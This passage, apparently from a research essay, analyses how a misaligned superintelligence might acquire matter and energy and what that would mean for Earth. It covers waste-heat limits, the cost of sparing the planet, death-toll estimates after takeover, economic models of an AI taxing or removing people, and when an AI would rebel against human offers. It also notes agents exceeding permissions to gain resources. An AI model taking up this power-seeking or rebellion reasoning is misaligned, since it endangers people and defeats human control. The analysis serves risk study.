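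Finally, an agent might object to acquisition itself. Bostrom lists reasons why a singleton might not develop a technology, and some also apply to expansion. The singleton might have a final value that forbids it, have made a binding promise not to do it, or worry that it would threaten the singleton's own stability. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, a dislike of seeking power is no more likely than a liking for it. That is fair if we are ignorant of the agent's goals, but designers can try to create such a dislike.

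An agent's designers would have to be careful about exactly what it disliked. If it objected only to taking other stars itself, it would leave them alone. But if it wanted nobody to touch those stars, it would have a reason to guard them, and it might need machines around every one to do so.

### What today's AI agents can tell us

The behaviour of AI agents in 2025 and 2026 is only limited evidence of whether a superintelligence would gather resources as a means to its goals. If an agent exceeds its permissions to get data, access or computing power for a task, it is using them as Bostrom would predict. But this doesn't show that it would keep acquiring them after finishing the task, or risk what it already had to get more. To test that, researchers would have to vary how much the agent starts with and see when it stops acquiring more. Reassuring answers from chatbots are weak evidence too.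 Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer evidently took account of the instruction's unstated limits, but it had nothing to gain by ignoring them.

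## What would each outcome mean for the Earth?

An agent's goals determine how much matter and energy it wants, but how it computes affects where it gets them. Compactness, transcension, aestivation and expansion have very different implications for distant galaxies, but they differ less for the Earth because all four start by using nearby matter and energy.

### Staying home on someone else's planet

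A compact mind has little use for distant hardware, which makes nearby matter more valuable to it. If a machine on the Earth needs all its parts within a tenth of a light-second of one another, it can't put some of them in the asteroid belt, or even on the Moon, so it has to use the Earth or move elsewhere. It might also want fuel, and so could want to take the Sun apart even if it had no interest in other stars. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun, only eight light-minutes away, contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years.

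*Prediction*, a post on LessWrong, argues that any uncontrollable AI would turn the Earth's surface into a giant computer. Whatever its final goal, such an AI would do better to become more intelligent first, so that it could find a better plan and prepare for possible rivals. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with squiggles might therefore make none for millions of years. A commenter objected that a planet is a poor place for computers because a sphere has little surface for shedding heat, and that orbits around the Sun would be better. The author replied that the Earth's surface would still be a step on the way. The commenter is probably right about where most of the computers would end up, so the danger to the Earth depends on how much the AI builds here before it leaves.

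Transcension would be no less harmful to the Earth, since the planet would presumably be among the first to become computing matter. The black-hole computers that Dvali and Osmanov propose would also be very dangerous to have nearby. Making just one of their one-second holes on the Earth each week would release about as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the planet over the same time, although neutrinos would carry some of it away.

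Aestivation might be the mildest outcome for the Earth, even though it begins with the conquest of everything within reach. A sleeping civilization wants to keep its matter for later, and people use very little. Humanity's power use of 2 × 10¹³ watts equals the energy in about seven tonnes of matter a year, so a billion years of it would use up roughly a trillionth of the Earth's mass. The civilization could tolerate that, but it would have good reason to stop us from launching probes or building a rival superintelligence. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel's argument against aestivation makes this outcome less likely, because if an agent loses nothing by computing early, it has a use for the Earth's matter now.

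An agent that wants to expand needs little from the Earth. Solar collectors made from a thousandth of Mercury could power the launches Armstrong and Sandberg describe. But the agent would presumably keep using the Sun after the last probe left.

| Outcome | Local acquisition | Cosmic acquisition | Likely effect on the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Strong reason to use the nearest matter and energy | Little, unless the agent imports fuel or runs many separate minds | Heat, and loss of land and materials |
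| Transcension | Turns the planets into dense computers | None in Smart's version | The planet becomes raw material |
| Aestivation | Takes control early but saves most matter for later | Everything within reach | People might survive under strict limits |
| Expansion | A small amount for the launches, and probably the Sun's output afterwards | Everything within reach | Depends on haste and on any concern for people |

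### How much heat can the Earth take?

A machine could make the Earth uninhabitable without wanting anything that people own. All the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, model this with a simple energy balance. If the planet absorbs F watts of sunlight per square metre and industry releases a further Q, its temperature rises from T₀ to

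T = T₀ × (1 + Q/F)^(1/4).

The Earth absorbs an average of about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. Its effective temperature is about 255 kelvin, the temperature at which a black sphere of the same size would radiate that much power. If industry released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from sunlight, Q/F would be 1 and the effective temperature would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, to about 303 kelvin.

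The surface is warmer than this because the atmosphere traps heat. If the atmosphere stayed the same, the average surface temperature would rise by the same factor, from 288 to about 342 kelvin (69 °C). Balbi and Lingam use two danger thresholds. Rapid warming of about 6 kelvin might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and a planet could start to lose its water at around 330 kelvin.

| Industrial heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Compared with present energy use | Rise in surface temperature |
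|---|---|---|
| 0.017% | 1 | 0.01 K |
| 8.6% | 500 times | 6 K |
| 72% | 4,300 times | 42 K |
| 100% | 6,000 times | 54 K |

These figures are probably too low, because the model leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. They apply to nuclear energy, fossil energy and energy beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, since most of the light they absorb would have warmed the planet anyway. Even covering the whole Earth with perfectly black panels would warm it by only about 27 kelvin, but it would leave nowhere to grow food.

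Machines that build more machines could reach the 6-kelvin threshold quickly. AI now uses about 5 × 10¹⁰ watts, and nearly 18 doublings would bring it to the threshold, which is 8.6% of the absorbed sunlight. That would take 18 years if capacity doubled every year, and about four months if it doubled every week. MIRI's *The Problem*, from the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, warns that engineering projects could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. That timeline is possible only if the machines double in weeks and have a new energy source that can keep up.

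More efficient computers would help only if the agent didn't use the energy saved to compute more. The reversible machine described earlier, which matches a Sun-powered sphere at 300 kelvin while releasing a millionth of the heat, would still release 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts, about 3,000 times the sunlight the Earth absorbs. On the Earth, it would raise the planet's effective temperature to around 1,900 kelvin.

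### What would it cost to leave us alone?

The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, but the share a superintelligence would give up to keep the planet lit depends on the design of its swarm of solar collectors. The Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth, and light from its edges reaches us at an angle, so a swarm at Mercury's distance would need a gap about 860,000 kilometres wide. This gap would let through one part in 73,000 of the Sun's light. Most of that light would miss the Earth, though collectors farther out could catch it. The superintelligence could also close the gap and light the Earth with lamps, which would take about one part in 700 million of the Sun's output if they were one-third efficient.

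Without lamps or a gap in the swarm, people would die, but perhaps not from the cold that Nate Soares of MIRI predicts in *But why would the AI kill us?*. A swarm inside the Earth's orbit has to radiate the energy it uses, and much of that energy would pass the Earth as infrared, so the planet might stay warm while its plants died from lack of light. A complete sphere at 300 kelvin would be slightly larger than the orbit of Mars, so the Earth would be inside it and still have sunlight. But unless the builders insulated the inner surface, heat from the sphere would raise the Earth's effective temperature to about 333 kelvin.

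The Earth accounts for a larger share of the matter the agent could use than of the sunlight. The planet has about 1/333,000 of the Sun's mass, a fraction more than 6,000 times as large as the fraction of sunlight it receives, and about half the mass of the four rocky planets. An agent that wanted to build a large, cold sphere out of solid material would therefore give up more by leaving the planet intact than by letting sunlight reach it.

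An agent might also use the Earth to save time. Soares suggests that burning the biosphere for energy could speed up the agent's work, letting its probes get to galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach. He recalls, without having checked the figure in years, that a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. An agent that already used all the sunlight reaching the ground would therefore gain ten days at most. Ord estimates that around three galaxies move out of reach each year, so ten days would save about a twelfth of a galaxy.

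The Earth is also a poor source of material for an agent that wants to build quickly. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes about seven times as much energy as lifting one out of Mercury's, and sunlight is nearly seven times as strong at Mercury.

Limiting industry on the Earth before enough of it had moved into space would cause a more serious delay. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guessed in a comment on Soares's post that keeping the planet livable would delay an AI by about a month rather than a year. This seems reasonable if the AI's industry grows fast. Suppose industry doubles every week on the ground and every two weeks in space, and the AI stops growth on the ground when industrial heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight, which would warm the surface by about 0.7 kelvin. The next hundredfold growth takes 6.6 doublings, so doing it in space adds less than seven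 weeks, and the AI loses about 0.4 of a galaxy. If doubling takes a year on the ground and two in space, the AI loses about 20 galaxies out of the 20 billion within reach.

Those losses are tiny for an agent without rivals, but they would be dangerous for an agent at war. If capacity doubles every week, an AI that pauses for four weeks ends up with a sixteenth of its rival's capacity. Christiano therefore thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doubts that such fights would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead.

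### Would a little concern be enough?

Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault's $77 was meant to show that a low price is no reason to buy something one doesn't want. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* adds that random generosity would not help either. If Arnault spent $77 on each of a series of random things, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

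Christiano accepts that an indifferent AI might kill everyone, but thinks complete indifference is unlikely. He estimates that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Human societies would spend more than a trillionth of their resources (about $100 a year) on many things, including the welfare of fictional characters and respect for gods they doubt exist. An AI's preferences may be just as messy, and could naturally include some about its creators. But Christiano notes that a slight preference for humans to be dead would matter just as much.

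How much an agent with a slight concern for the Earth would give up to protect it depends on how the agent values large amounts of resources. Suppose that an agent with only one star would give up at most a millionth of it to keep the Earth alive. If every extra star is worth the same to the agent, it will still give up at most a millionth of a star once it can reach billions of galaxies. It would provide the lamps, but it would not wait seven weeks and lose 0.4 of a galaxy. If each doubling of its resources is worth the same to it, it will give up a millionth of whatever it has. A millionth of the 20 billion galaxies within reach is 20,000 galaxies, which would cover a delay of about 6,700 years at a loss of three galaxies a year. Christiano's argument therefore works well for agents with diminishing returns but poorly for agents that want as much as possible of one thing.

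Soares thinks that making an AI care about us even a little is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that the AI would have to care in exactly the right way. An AI that liked humans might still edit them, just as people who love nature might remove parasites that torture their hosts. An AI that counted all animals as people might build a paradise for nematodes. An AI that wanted people to get what they wished for might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction.

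This is a strong argument against expecting a good future from an AI that cares slightly, but a weaker one against expecting survival. Several of the supplement's examples leave people alive, but confined to a small world or ruled by the values of the 2020s. Carl Shulman, another researcher who commented on Soares's post, objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families are killed than about who controls the galaxies.

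An AI that wanted to keep people might still not want to keep the Earth. Yudkowsky notes that humanity's bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the power the planet receives from the Sun. Growing food would take much more, but the AI could still house everyone in an artificial habitat using far less energy than it takes to light the Earth.

Soares argued that an AI would kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Shulman replied that it could easily keep them under guard instead, because even several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with what the people themselves need. That seems right for an established superintelligence, though a weaker AI in the middle of a takeover might find killing easier.

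### Sparing the Earth as a precaution

An agent with no concern for people might still spare them because someone else might care about them. Shulman mentions their value for science and trade, and uncertainty about how other powerful beings would respond to their destruction. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that a civilization as large as the agent's own would give up a millionth of its territory to have the Earth spared. The expected reward is two galaxies, which is more than the agent would lose through a seven-week delay. If the chance is one in a million, the expected reward is only 0.02 of a galaxy and the precaution isn't worthwhile.

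An agent could also take this precaution without leaving anyone on the Earth. Soares agrees that it might record people's brains and sell the records to aliens, which would let it use the planet in the meantime. A more speculative concern is that the agent might be in a simulation run by somebody testing how it treats weaker beings. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* calls the possibility that we live in a simulation a huge complication and sets it aside. Analyzing it further is hard because we would have to guess what the simulators wanted.

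Estimates of the death toll differ widely, and all are rough judgements that nobody has a way to test. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people. He later lowered this to about 20%, with a 40% chance that it would kill more than half. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also argues that large numbers of deaths are likely but extinction is unlikely. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in soon, but that figure also includes the chance that a takeover happens.

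### Would people be worth more alive?

Trade could protect people even from an agent with no concern for them. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an AI that wants resources and gives human welfare no weight, and asks when it would stop short of taking everything. The paper's four models give people progressively less power:

- People can punish theft, so the AI trades with them.
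- They can't punish it but can flee to rival AIs, so it takes only part of what they produce.
- They can't flee either, but the AI leaves them enough to keep producing, as a dictator does who expects to collect taxes for years.
- The AI has only one chance to take anything, so people produce just enough for themselves until it pays them in advance.

In the third model, the AI can collect a tax T every year or seize S at once and only s in each later year, because people who have lost everything produce less. If δ is the value it puts on next year's income relative to this year's, taxing is better when

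δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

With S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, the AI prefers taxes if δ is at least 0.74. Thompson concludes that the AI would seize everything only if it is impatient and people can neither punish it nor escape. He expects it to be patient because a digital mind with backups could last indefinitely.

The model leaves out what the AI could do with the land, sunlight and materials that people use. If it could produce r a year with these resources after removing the people, r would replace s in the formula. If r is 20, the AI has to be more patient to keep people, with δ at least 0.875. If r is 30 or more, even a very patient AI has no reason to keep people, because the machines that replace them bring in at least as much as the tax, and greater patience then strengthens the case for removing them.

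Thompson's defence, given in a footnote, is comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better than people at mining zinc, its processors may have more valuable work to do, so it gains by leaving the mining to them. Yudkowsky replies that this principle shows how two parties can gain from trade if both continue to exist, but does not show that keeping the weaker one alive is the best use of the resources it lives on. For example, horses could still pull carts after the lorry was invented, but their work was often worth less than the cost of their hay.

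A rough calculation supports Yudkowsky. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels on that land, at 20% efficiency, would supply around 80 kilowatts. At the efficiency of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system, this could power 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, 16 times the figure Bostrom uses for a human mind. The best ordinary chips that Ho and colleagues think possible could perform over 200 times as many operations with the same power. The AI would also need software that used those operations as effectively as a brain does, and robots for physical work, but a superintelligence would presumably have both.

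Competition between AIs wouldn't protect people from heat either. People could move from one AI's territory to another's, but all the territories share one atmosphere, and each AI would suffer only part of the damage its own heat caused. Thompson suggests that if an AI didn't need people's products, people could pay it to pollute less. But it is unclear what they could pay a self-sufficient AI with.

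The argument applies better to the years before an AI can run its own mines, factories and power stations. During that time, even an AI with no concern for people would lose by killing its workforce. The outcomes that Thompson counts as avoiding catastrophe under an all-powerful AI include permanent taxation without consent and a form of slavery in which the owner keeps people healthy because healthy people produce more.

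### Which risks depend on the stars?

Most arguments that a superintelligence could kill or disempower humanity depend only on the claim that it would want nearby resources. MIRI describes three ways a superintelligence could do this harm: it could take the resources people live on, remove people because they might build a competitor, or ruin the planet with its machinery. In none of these cases does it need to want anything from other stars, and the second requires only that it wants to stay in control.

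Yudkowsky's explanation of why AIs would not all settle for a few gigawatts is also local. If a company's AI went to live in the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel, the company would count the project as a failure and build another. This commercial pressure favours AIs that work hard on problems customers care about. It gives little reason to expect those AIs to be interested in Andromeda, since no customer could wait millions of years for the results.

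The local version would also be enough to cause the permanent loss of humanity's future. If a machine killed everyone and then never left the Earth, the people who might have lived around other stars would still never exist. The machine's use of those stars would matter only if it was good or bad in itself, or if it harmed somebody already there.

| Risk | Does it need local acquisition? | Does it need cosmic acquisition? |
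|---|---|---|
| Death from heat, waste or loss of land | Yes | No |
| Killing people to prevent a rival AI | No, only a wish to stay in control | No |
| War between AIs that kills bystanders | Usually | No |
| Loss of humanity's future in space | Only if that is how humanity is lost | No |
| A race that gives the winner lasting control of other stars | Usually, to get started | Yes |
| Filling galaxies with suffering minds | Usually, to get started | Yes |
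| Destroying or confining alien civilizations | Usually, to get started | Yes |

Some dangers don't depend on either version. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes new weapons and a takeover by the people who control a superintelligence among its main challenges. Both could arise even if the AI had no goals of its own.

The cosmic version can also make a takeover on the Earth more tempting. Suppose people offer an AI 1% of the Sun's output for cooperating, and it would lose everything if it rebelled and failed. If it values every star equally but can use only the Sun, it should rebel only if its chance of success is above 1%. If it also wants the Milky Way's 100 billion stars, a chance of one in ten trillion is enough. People could offer it a share of those stars instead, but it would have to trust them to hand over the stars later.
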